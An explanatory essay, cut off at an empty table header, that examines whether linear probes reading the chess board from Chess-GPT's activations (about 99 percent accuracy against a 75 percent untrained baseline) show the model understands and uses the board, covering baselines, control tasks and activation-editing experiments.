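# Does 75 to 99 percent probe accuracy show that a language model understands the chess board?

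## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A chess language model is a neural network trained only on written records of chess games. It has the same general design as the models behind chatbots but is much smaller, and its only task is to continue a text. It gets no picture of the board, list of the pieces or statement of the rules. Suppose the model receives the text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which records White's first two moves and Black's reply in a very common opening. As the network processes this text, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can copy and pass to a small separate classifier called a probe. The probe then classifies all 64 squares. It labels f3 as holding a white knight and g1, where that knight started, as empty.

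In the best-known experiment of this kind, the probe was correct on more than 99 percent of squares when applied to Chess-GPT, a trained model, and on about 75 percent when applied to an untrained network. Whether these figures show that the model understands the board depends partly on what a probe measures and partly on what we mean by understanding.

### How a game becomes text

A language model splits text into units called tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers that determine how it transforms its input) to raise the probability of that token. This is called next-token prediction, and it makes no explicit reference to a chess board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation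 in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained Chess-GPT with single characters as tokens, from a vocabulary of 32. After "1.e4 e5 2.N", such a model has to spread its probability over the characters that could continue a knight move, ideally with most of it on "f".

The experiments use two ways of writing moves. Both name squares by a letter for the column, a to h, and a number for the row, 1 to 8. Chess-GPT's training text is in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual format for game records, which gives the piece and the square it moves to. For example, "Nf3" is a knight move to f3. Pawns have no letter, so "e4" is a pawn move, and "x" marks a capture. The other notation comes from the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) and gives the starting square and the destination, so a knight move from g1 to f3 is "g1f3".

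PGN usually omits the square a piece moves from, while UCI omits the type of piece. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, preferred UCI because it lets a researcher test a model on one particular piece. In their running example, White has bishops on c1 and f1 that could both move, so the letter "B" does not identify which one is meant, but the token "f1" does. The model's next token then gives that bishop's destination. If that token is g1, the model has apparently lost track of which piece is on f1, since a bishop cannot move sideways. If it is g2, the model has apparently lost track of the pawn on that square.

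Neither notation states the position, so anything that needs the position must compute it from the moves. Suppose the game above continues "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6". Black's knight moves to c6, White's bishop captures it there, and a black pawn captures the bishop. The text names c6 three times, once for each piece, but only the pawn is still there. The pawn came from d7, which is now empty, but the text never mentions d7. In UCI the three moves are "b8c6", "b5c6" and "d7c6", which don't show that the last two were captures.

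Board state means which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares. For the full state of a game, *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) adds whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available, whether a pawn can capture en passant (a special capture that is legal for one move only), and two move counters. These additions matter because the same arrangement of pieces can allow different moves. For example, if a king has moved off its square and back, castling is no longer legal, even though the pieces stand where they did before.

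### Activations and linear probes

Chess-GPT is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and comes in versions with 8 and 16 layers. At every position in the text, each layer outputs a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network that transforms the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The activations after layer 6 therefore contain the initial encoding of the current token plus everything the first six layers have added, which makes them a natural place to look for a board if the network computes one.

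To build a probe, researchers take the finished language model and freeze its weights. They run it over a set of games, save the activations from one layer, and label each saved list with the true contents of the squares at that point in the game. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the lists. For one square and one layer, Karvonen's probe is

P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of 512 activations and W is a table of 512 by 13 weights. The 13 columns stand for the 13 things a square can hold: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in either of two colours. Multiplying A by a column gives a weighted sum of the activations, which serves as the score for that class. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the 13 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the probe's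 answer. Because the probe does nothing except take weighted sums, it is called linear. Each square has its own table, with 6,656 weights, and each layer has its own set of tables.

Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, keeping both sets out of the language model's training data. A probe that had only stored the answers for its training games would do badly on the test games.

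How the pieces are labeled also affects what a linear probe can find. Absolute coding labels each piece white or black. Relative coding labels it "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the side to move, so a white pawn is "mine" on White's turns and "yours" on Black's.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, proposed the relative labels "mine" and "yours" for a model of Othello, a simpler board game played with two-coloured discs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model, unlike a human player, moves for both sides in turn, so these labels may suit it even if they look unnatural to a human spectator. The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Translating "mine" into "white" means flipping the label on every other move, and no single weighted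 sum of "mine or yours" and "whose turn" performs that flip. A probe for white and black could therefore fail on activations that accurately encode the board as "mine" and "yours". Karvonen avoids this problem by training one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, so that within each set "mine" always means the same colour. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude more generally that a claim of this sort is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the property.

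### Two readings of a high score

Karvonen uses the probe to address an older dispute about language models. Some critics attribute the models' apparent competence largely to surface statistics, meaning patterns in which strings tend to follow others. Others think the models form, at least to some extent, a world model, which is an internal representation of a situation and the rules by which it changes, used to produce the output. Chess is convenient for testing this because the true board is known at every point of every game. If a network trained only to predict characters represents the board accurately, it has recovered something the text doesn't contain explicitly, and an explanation purely in terms of strings leaves that out. Karvonen also argues that because the board is not a linear function of the text and a linear probe has little capacity, a successful probe means the network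 must have done the nonlinear computation.

The opposing view starts from how the experiment works. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that the probe and the model learn separately and for different purposes. Once researchers have saved the activations, the model's own task plays no further part, so the probe's score is the same whether or not the model's predictions depend on the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information from earlier processing that later layers never use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, warn that a probe may therefore suggest a correct world model where there is none.

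These positions conflict less than they seem to. A board representation learned in training would count against the crudest version of the surface-statistics view even if the model never used it, and Belinkov's objection allows that the model might use it. They disagree about how strongly the presence of a board suggests its use. Training rewards only better prediction, so a board that appears during training is probably there because it helps. That seems a fair guess and a good reason to investigate further. But a probe can reach the same score by combining many partial clues, each of which the network keeps for some narrower purpose, even if no part of the network uses the board as a whole.

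### Five claims and their tests

"The model understands the board" can mean at least five things:

1. The board is decodable: a probe can read it from the activations.
2. Training put it there.
3. The model uses it to choose its output.
4. It stays correct in unfamiliar games.
5. The model knows what positions mean for play.

Each claim requires more than the one before, but a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, a model could play legally in every unfamiliar game using a board stored in a form that no linear probe can read. A probe score alone measures only decodability. Researchers have tested the other claims with different experiments on chess models, Othello models and a model trained on taxi routes.

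Even a claim of decodability requires a check on the probe. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers attach random labels to the same inputs and train the probe again. The probe can then succeed only by memorising, so the difference between its real score and its control score shows how much of the result comes from information in the activations. A low real score does not show that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too weak or designed for the wrong encoding.

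Researchers can test what training contributed by fitting the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. The probe's accuracy on this untrained baseline is rarely near zero, because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information from random features. The baseline also limits Karvonen's argument from linearity, because an untrained network also transforms its input in non-linear ways, so some of the difficult computation comes from the network's design rather than its training.

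Showing that the model uses the board information a probe decodes requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and observing the output. Karvonen writes the change as x′ = x + αp, where x is the list of activations, p is a direction taken from the probe's weights, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Subtracting the direction for "my pawn on c2" should delete that pawn from the internal board without altering the game text. If the model's choices depend on the decoded board, it should stop moving the pawn and make moves that are legal without it. Researchers can also erase the board information and see whether performance falls. A clear drop is evidence that the model uses the information, provided the erasure removed nothing else. If performance doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy.

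Human games cover a small and repetitive part of legal chess, so a model can do well on new ones with the help of memorised openings and typical piece placements. Walker and Lyons therefore test on unfamiliar games, in which a program picks every move at random from the legal ones. The rules are the same, but the positions are unlike those in human games. Balogh and Jelasity go further by using an opponent that searches for legal moves that lead the model into error. Their standard is soundness, which means that the model selects a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can still continue. A single counterexample disproves soundness, but it can't be proved by any finite number of successes. Soundness concerns only moves, so a model could represent the board correctly and still break a rule, or represent a distant corner incorrectly and still move legally. A model would also be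 sound if it could identify only one legal move in each position.

Knowing what a position means for play is a separate skill from knowing where the pieces stand. It includes recognizing that a piece is undefended or that one side is winning, facts that even a perfect record of the pieces' locations does not contain explicitly. A test of this skill has to evaluate the model's choice of moves or its assessment of positions, preferably in positions where familiar patterns give the wrong answer. Toshniwal and colleagues separate the two skills by scoring each predicted move twice, once for whether it is legal and once for whether it is the move the player actually made. The separation is imperfect when the training games come from strong players. Balogh and Jelasity point out that next-token training on such games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones, because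 good players make neither.

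## What 75 and 99 percent measure in Chess-GPT

The 8-layer version of Chess-GPT has 25 million weights and the 16-layer version has 50 million. Karvonen trained both on 16 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The games came to 6.5 billion characters of text, or about 400 per game, enough for roughly 35 moves by each side. Earlier researchers had read the board state from an Othello model trained on randomly generated games, but had poor results with one trained on about 133,000 human games. Karvonen suspected that the set of human games was too small, so he used one 120 times as large.

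The smaller version made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one 99.8 percent. Counting draws as half a win, the smaller scored 46 percent and the larger 64 percent against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at its weakest level (roughly 1300 on the Elo rating scale for chess players). In a random sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying whole games from memory. Karvonen thought it plausible that the model kept track of the board instead, and he trained the probes to test this.

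He used the probes from the previous section and reported the accuracy at the best layer for both models and for untrained networks of the same two sizes. The last column below converts his percentages into numbers of squares.

| Network | Square accuracy | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 0.26 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 0.58 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 16.2 |
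| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 16.0 |

In this experiment, 75 percent is the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network. The 99 percent figure is meaningful only when compared with that baseline, so "75 to 99 percent" should not be read as a range from fair to excellent knowledge of the board.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

The probe reaches 75 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights, because it is trained on the true boards from 10,000 games and learns what a chess board usually looks like.

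Empty squares account for much of the score. At the start of a game 32 of the 64 squares are empty, and every capture adds one. A probe that predicted "empty" for every square would score 50 percent on the first move, 69 percent with 20 pieces left and 75 percent with 16.

Pieces that haven't moved yet also make high accuracy easier to reach. After "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", the starting position is still correct for 58 of the 64 squares, or 91 percent. After the longer opening in the previous section, which ended with Black's pawn capturing on c6, it is correct for 52 squares, or 81 percent.

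To use both facts well, the probe needs a rough measure of how far the game has gone. An untrained network can supply this because its activations depend on position in the text. The probe can then predict the starting pieces early on and an increasingly empty board as the game goes on, without any information about which moves the players made.

Karvonen's scores for individual pieces fit this account. He reports them as F1 scores, which combine two measures. For white knights, say, precision P is the share of squares labelled "white knight" that really hold one, and recall R is the share of actual white knights that the probe finds. Then

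F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score for a piece type is 1 if the probe finds every piece of that type and never reports one where there is none. A probe that never names a knight gets 0 for knights, however many empty squares it identifies correctly, so F1 removes most of the credit that square accuracy gives for guessing "empty".

In the untrained networks, F1 is about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces. Knights and bishops score lowest, at 0.47 to 0.52, while rooks and kings reach 0.64 to 0.68. This is roughly the order one would expect if the probe relied on starting squares and typical placements. Knights and bishops tend to leave their starting squares early and can end up on many others, whereas a rook often stays in its corner for a long time and a king usually stands on its original square or where castling puts it. In the trained networks, every score is between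 0.97 and 0.998, and the differences between pieces almost disappear.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, using the 8-layer model. The paper is mainly about sparse autoencoders, or dictionaries, which learn without labels to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of recurring patterns. To read a board from a dictionary, the researchers searched 1,000 games for patterns that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95 percent precision. They then used those patterns to predict the boards in another 1,000 games.

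The researchers first tried a dictionary for layer 1, where linear probes find very little of the board. Its F1 score was 0.01 when they ignored pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 when they counted them. They attribute the higher score to early positions, which one can mostly reconstruct from their place in the text alone.

The trained network's 99 percent does not depend mainly on empty squares and pieces still at home. When the researchers masked both, the linear probe at layer 6 scored 0.98, compared with 0.99 on all squares. The same mask left an untrained network with 0.26. The gap between the two networks is therefore 72 percentage points on squares holding pieces that have moved, compared with 24 on the whole board. The untrained network's 0.26 may come from placements that are common in human games, such as a knight on f3 or a castled king, though the researchers did not break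 the figure down.

### Whether the untrained network is the right baseline

An untrained network is a convenient baseline, but probes on it can miss information that is explicit in the text. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, so a few lines of code could always tell whether the player to move is in check by looking for that sign after the last move. Yet when Karvonen and colleagues trained probes to detect check, the F1 score was 1.00 for the trained network and 0.00 for the untrained one. For castling rights, the untrained network scored 0.89, because these rights correlate with the move number and castling has its own notation. Scores from an untrained network may therefore differ widely between properties that are equally easy to get from the text.

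A crude rule could predict the board with almost no knowledge of how pieces move. It starts from the initial position and, at every move, writes the named piece onto its destination without emptying the square it came from. After the opening that ended with the capture on c6, this rule gets 56 squares right, or 88 percent, against 81 percent for the unchanged starting position. It gets worse later in the game because most moves leave a copy of the piece on its old square. Neither of the two chess papers reports the score of a rule like this, although researchers have computed such baselines for Othello.

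The choice of baseline matters less here than it might, because the trained networks score so high. One can express their result as a gain over the baseline, meaning the share of the possible improvement that they achieve. For the 16-layer model this is

(99.6 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) ≈ 98 percent

and for the 8-layer model about 96 percent. Suppose that a clever rule using only surface clues could reach 90 percent on the same games. The gain for the larger model would still be 96 percent. A floor would have to come very close to 99 before the conclusion changed.

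Karvonen also probed for the strength of the players, but the evidence there is much weaker than the evidence for the board. A probe on the trained model predicted White's Elo rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games fell between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close. He then switched to a question that was easier to score, whether a player was below 1550 or above 2050. Accuracy was 90.5 percent for the trained 16-layer network and 69.3 percent for the untrained one, which is real evidence that training added something.

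### From single squares to whole boards

An error rate of 0.4 percent per square is small, but a chess player needs all 64 squares to be right. When Karvonen first published his results online, the square accuracy was 99.2 percent. A reader replied that this could mean only half the positions were entirely right, and asked whether he had checked. The published paper reports square accuracies and F1 scores but not whole-board accuracy. The follow-up on dictionaries doesn't report whole-board accuracy either, but averages F1 scores over boards.

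Square accuracy alone does not determine the missing number, the share of boards with every square correct, because that depends on how the errors are distributed. At 99.6 percent accuracy, a board has 0.256 wrong squares on average. If no board has more than one wrong square, 25.6 percent of boards contain an error and 74.4 percent are perfect. If all the errors fall on boards that are wrong on every square, 99.6 percent are perfect. If errors are independent, about 77 percent (0.996^64) are perfect.

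| How the errors fall | Perfect boards at 99.6% | Perfect boards at 99.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong square on each faulty board | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Independently on every square | 77% | 56% |
| Two wrong squares on each faulty board | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| All 64 squares wrong on each faulty board | 99.6% | 99.1% |

Errors on neighbouring or related squares are unlikely to be independent. If the probe misses a knight's last move, it will probably get two squares wrong, showing the knight on its old square and not on its new one. That would favour the row with 87 and 71 percent, though this is only a guess. Rounding also adds uncertainty. A reported 99.6 can stand for anything from 99.55 to 99.65, which under independence gives a result between 75 and 80 percent.

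The F1 scores suggest that the probe cannot reach the top of the range. For the opponent's king, the probe on layer 12 of the 16-layer model scored 0.983. Every position has exactly one such king, so if misses and false alarms are about equally common, the probe misses it in about 1.7 percent of positions. Its reconstruction of the board is wrong in all of those positions, regardless of the other squares.

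Some of these errors may come from the probes rather than the model. Karvonen's 64 probes work separately, so together they can predict a board with two white kings or none. A decoder that chose the most probable legal arrangement could correct some of these mistakes from the same activations. Whole-board accuracy therefore measures the model and the probes together, just as square accuracy does.

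The averages also hide differences between stages of the game. Openings are easy, as the results from untrained networks show. If half the test positions had no errors, the other half would average 0.51 wrong squares, and only about 60 percent of those boards would be perfect if errors on different squares were independent. Whole-board accuracy for each move number, as well as overall, would therefore be useful. Walker and Lyons use a still stricter standard as their benchmark's main measure. A state counts as correct only if the model gets all 75 labels right, 64 for the squares and 11 for such things as castling rights and the move counters.

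I think the arithmetic supports at most a narrow conclusion about understanding, which is that the probe reads almost every square correctly from the larger model but quite possibly gets at least one square wrong in one out of every four or five positions.

### Whether the probe did the work

Another worry is that the probe itself learned the task and would have done so from almost any input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control tasks mentioned in the previous section to measure this.

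Their probes read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. They called the difference between a probe's part-of-speech score and its control score its selectivity.

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the neural network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. This supports Karvonen's choice of linear probes. But 71 percent is still high for meaningless labels, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that linear probes also have a significant capacity to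 memorise.

They also found a case in which an untrained baseline made it look as if training had added nothing. Probes scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained version, but selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Their explanation is that the probe on the untrained network identified individual words and matched them to their usual parts of speech, which was harder to do from the trained layer. The two checks measure different things, so a careful study would report both.

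Researchers disagree about how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a controlled baseline but objects to giving each word a single fixed label. The control task labels "love" the same way every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. A probe therefore does best by purely memorising the labels, and the task hardly resembles language.

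The same difficulty is worse in chess, which has no obvious equivalent of a recurring word. Whole positions rarely repeat after the opening. The move number recurs in every game, but it is also the clue that inflates the untrained model's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models that write out their reasoning, addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from the reasoning will work when transplanted, which depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs. One of its controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

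A control task for chess would shuffle the true boards among games at the same move number. A probe trained on the shuffled boards could learn what a typical board looks like at move 12, but nothing about the board in a particular game. Its score would show how much of the 99 percent comes from the move number. Karvonen reports no control task.

Still, memorisation is unlikely to explain his result. At about 35 moves per side, 10,000 games give each probe about 350,000 examples to fit 6,656 weights, and the test games are new. The same size and kind of probe, trained on the same number of games, was only 75 percent accurate on untrained networks. If the probe could reach his accuracy without help from a trained network, it should have done so there too.

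### Whether random features are enough

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes a further argument, about the network rather than the probe. It starts from a known mathematical result. Suppose an untrained network with random weights turns its input into a list of numbers. If the list is long enough, then under fairly general conditions some weighted sum of those numbers comes as close as one likes to any sufficiently smooth property of the input. In the limit, therefore, a successful linear probe shows only that the list was long.

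They contrast two kinds of network that can give the same probe score. In what they call a linear world model, the properties of interest account for most of the variation in the activations:

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations, z(x) the list of standardised properties, W a table of weights, μ a constant and ε a remainder that is small compared with Wz. In the opposite case, called a kernel machine, the properties are still readable, but they make up a small part of a large, mostly unrelated structure.

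Ordinary probes predict z from f. To tell the two cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three other tests:

- Reverse predictivity: predict f from z, and measure what share of the variance in the activations the properties explain.
- Spectral concentration: find the directions in which the activations vary most, and check whether these directions are linear functions of the properties.
- Transfer: train the probe under one set of conditions and test it under another.

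In a simulation with two hidden properties, a linear probe could read both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 numbers wide. At a width of 1,024, forward prediction was essentially perfect with or without training. But reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 for one trained with the penalty. Training that produces a perfect probe score therefore may not make the properties dominant.

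They then studied models that process images. One of these, DINOv3, represents each picture as a list of 768 numbers, and they used linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from this list. The probes explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions, compared with 33 percent for an untrained copy. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, though still far higher than the untrained copy's 0.02. When the drawing style changed between training and testing, the average correlation for the trained model fell from 0.91 to 0.65. They place such models somewhere between the two extremes.

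It is unclear how much of this applies to chess, because Kutluozen and colleagues tested a simulation and vision models and mention board-state probes only as a possible future application. A chess model that scored low on their tests could also still represent the board with another kind of structure, such as a curved surface.

Karvonen's results from untrained networks answer part of the argument. These networks have random weights but the same design as the trained ones, with lists of 512 numbers, and the probe got 75 percent from them, or an F1 of 0.26 with the easy squares masked. Random features at this width are not enough to read a chess board. This isn't too surprising, since a board is not a smooth function of the text. Changing one character can put a different piece on a square and alter every later capture there.

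But the 75 percent baseline might have been higher with better tuning, because Karvonen used a single setting for all his probes. In the vision experiment, the untrained score doubled from 33 to 66 percent of the variance when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it in advance. Still, the chess baseline would have to rise a great deal for the difference to matter.

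The other part of the argument remains open because nobody seems to have measured reverse predictivity in Chess-GPT. We don't know whether the board accounts for most of the variation at layer 6 or only a small part. The dictionary results hint that the board is prominent, since dictionaries are trained without chess labels and there is no special reason for them to recover a board unless it stands out in some way. The best ones reconstructed boards with an F1 of 0.85 from the trained model and 0.01 from an untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues also report that many of the patterns they found reflect surface properties, such as the presence of certain characters, so the layer evidently holds other information too.

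### Which claims the 99 percent supports

The 99 percent accuracy directly supports one of the five claims in the previous section, that the board is decodable. This support is strong for single squares in these two networks and in games between people, but weaker for complete boards.

The contrast with the untrained networks shows that training turned the moves into a form from which a weighted sum can recover the board. This is a substantial achievement, since it means working out where pieces came from and which ones have left the board. However, the moves determine the board completely, so any network that preserves the moves also preserves the information about the board in some form, and a linear probe can miss it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two properties share a single number. When both are rare, a non-linear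 decoder recovers them almost perfectly, while no linear decoder can explain more than half the variance of either. The untrained chess networks may likewise contain more information about the board than 75 percent suggests.

The remaining claims need evidence beyond probe accuracy. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a network's internal features on six levels, from the mere presence of information to a full account of the computation. A probe score supports a claim at the second level, that a stated kind of decoder can access the information. The claim that the network causally uses the information is at the fifth. Karvonen's test games come from the same website as the training games, so they don't test unfamiliar positions, and the probe's labels record only where the pieces stand.

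I think the probe results are about as strong as probing evidence can be that Chess-GPT has learned a readable representation of the board, and a higher score would add very little. The open question is whether Chess-GPT uses that representation when it produces a move, which Karvonen tested by deleting pieces from the activations.

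## Whether Chess-GPT uses the board that the probe reads

A network can contain information that does not affect its output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. For instance, every sentence might be in the past tense. Tracking the property could not help a model with its task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

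A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency. In chess, a probe that finds the white king on g1 might partly be detecting that the text contains the symbol for castling. The probe would usually be right, but the network might not use its record of that symbol as information about g1.

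Experiments suggest that language models use some of the information that probes can read but depend little on other information. In a study that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) probed a model for subject-verb agreement, then used the probe to adjust the activations. The model's general performance changed little, but it did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so it evidently used what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes. Even when probes had read a property very accurately, removing it did not always make the model much worse at predicting words.

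*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probing only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm by other means, such as interventions. For Chess-GPT, the hypothesis is that the model's moves depend on the board that the probe reads.

### Deleting a piece from the activations

Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT uses this board by changing the model's internal board while leaving the text of the game the same. In his main example, the model's most probable move was a white pawn from c2 to c3. To try to erase that pawn from the internal board, he took the column of weights for "my pawn" from the c2 probe, scaled it to a standard length, multiplied it by a chosen strength and subtracted it from the activations. He repeated the subtraction at four layers in the smaller model and five in the larger one.

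He then deletes the pawn from a copy of the real board and has the edited model write five moves, drawn at random according to its probabilities. If the edit works, these moves should be legal on the board without the pawn.

He deletes the piece that the model is most likely to move, which makes the model's most likely move illegal. As he explains in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, removing a random piece would leave most of the existing moves legal. The model probably wouldn't have moved that piece anyway, so even an edit with no effect would score well.

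He did this in 5,000 positions, which gives 25,000 moves for each row of the table.

| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, with edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, with edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The edit reduced the share of moves that were illegal on the edited board from about 60 percent to 8 to 10 percent. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically moves of the deleted piece. The probe's direction therefore strongly affects the output, in the way one would predict if the model used the board.

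### What the edited model does with the empty square

The model could score 92 percent without treating c2 as empty. If the edit only stopped the model from moving the pawn, the model would choose another move. Nearly all of its other moves are legal with or without the pawn, so it would score close to 100 percent on the edited board. This is a serious possibility because the deleted piece is always the one the model was about to move, and the direction for "my pawn on c2" could overlap with whatever raises the probability of moving that pawn.

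A stricter test is to look for moves that only the deletion makes legal, such as a queen on d3 moving to c2. Karvonen doesn't report how common these were, but his table limits the possible number. The model's score on the original board fell from about 99.9 percent to 85.4 percent. If the model had only stopped moving the pawn, its score would have barely changed, because its other moves would still be legal on that board. Karvonen attributes the drop to moves into occupied squares.

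Let b be the share of moves that are legal only on the edited board, and a the share that are legal only on the original. Moves that are legal on both count equally towards both scores. Assuming he checked the same moves against both boards, the difference between the scores for the 16-layer model is

b − a = 92.0 − 85.4 = 6.6 percentage points

b is at least 6.6 percent, because a cannot be negative, and at most 14.6 percent, because that share of moves was illegal on the original board. For the 8-layer model, the same calculation puts b between 8.6 and 18.2 percent. Without the edit, such moves made up at most 0.1 percent of the larger model's moves and 0.2 percent of the smaller one's.

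The lower score on the original board contains some of the best evidence in the experiment that Chess-GPT uses the board the probe reads. At least 45 percent of the moves that were illegal on that board were legal once the piece was gone. If the network were damaged and simply producing garbled moves, those moves would not be especially likely to land on or pass through the one square that had just become free.

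Researchers have applied the stricter test more directly in simpler board games. Nanda and colleagues edited an Othello model so that it predicted newly legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports edits to a model of a game whose squares each have three possible states. The paper accepts an edit only if the new board is possible and has a different set of legal moves, and it compares the model's predictions with that whole set.

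This comparison would be harder in chess because a model trained on human games gives very little probability to most legal moves. One could instead choose positions where the deletion allows an obviously good move, such as checkmate along the cleared line, and measure how often the model plays it.

Karvonen's edit also has side effects. After he deleted the pawn on c2, the probe no longer found it there, but the positions of the other white pawns became less distinct. The strength of the edit needs tuning. If it is too low, the model makes the same illegal moves as before, and if it is too high, the model writes random characters.

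When Karvonen searched for an edit strength separately for each move, he found one that produced a legal move about 98 percent of the time. He treats this as an upper bound because the search relies on knowing which moves turned out to be legal. Trying many strengths also gives each position more chances to succeed by luck. He says in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that it is hard to tell whether the errors at a fixed strength come from a crude edit or a poor internal board.

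In one alternative, he added the direction for "empty" on c2 while subtracting the direction for the pawn, and the success rate fell. It should have risen if the probe's 13 classes matched the network's own encoding exactly, so the result suggests that they don't.

### Which layers respond to the edit

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, using a greater strength than in the main experiment. The share of moves that were legal on the edited board depended heavily on which layer was edited.

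| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The last column compares each figure with the 41.0 percent that the same model scored without any edit. At the first two layers, the model did much worse with the edit than without it. Probes find very little of the board in the first layer, so a probe direction from that layer probably doesn't usefully represent a piece, and subtracting it mainly damages the model.

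Editing only the best single layer scored within five points of the multi-layer edit. Edits at later layers had less effect, and an edit at the last layer scored only 1.5 points above no edit. By then, the network has no further layers to compute what an empty c2 implies, and the next character is mostly determined, so changing the board has little influence.

One would expect this pattern if the middle layers build a board and the later layers use it to choose a move. It also means that the layer with the most accurate probe need not be the layer where the board matters most. Karvonen's table lists the 85.5 percent under layer 5, while the caption calls it layer 4. Under either numbering, the edit works best before layer 6, where the probe for this model is most accurate.

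*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a similar mismatch in a case study of a chess transformer that outputs an evaluation. The study looks at absolute pins, in which a piece cannot leave a line because it shields its own king from attack. In both sizes of the model, the layers where a probe read pins best were not the layers where an edit had the largest effect.

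### The same test on another chess model

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran the deletion test on their own model in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained the model, which has 12 layers with 768 activations each, on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. Its recommended moves are legal 99.9 percent of the time.

Their probes are less accurate than the ones for Chess-GPT. The best classify 95 percent of squares correctly, which leaves about three wrong per board. A probe on the initial encoding of the current token and its position in the text, before any layer had added information from earlier moves, scored 78 percent, close to the 75 percent for probes on untrained versions of Chess-GPT.

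Instead of sampling moves, they measured how much probability the model gives to legal tokens. For a board B, the score is

P(B) = sum of y(v) over every token v that can form part of a legal move on B

where y(v) is the model's probability for token v. A move in this notation takes at least two tokens. If the next token is a starting square, it counts as legal as long as the piece there has some legal move. The measure is therefore more forgiving than Karvonen's check of complete moves, and a model that had only stopped moving the deleted piece would again do well.

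| Change to the activations | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal tokens |
|---|---|---|
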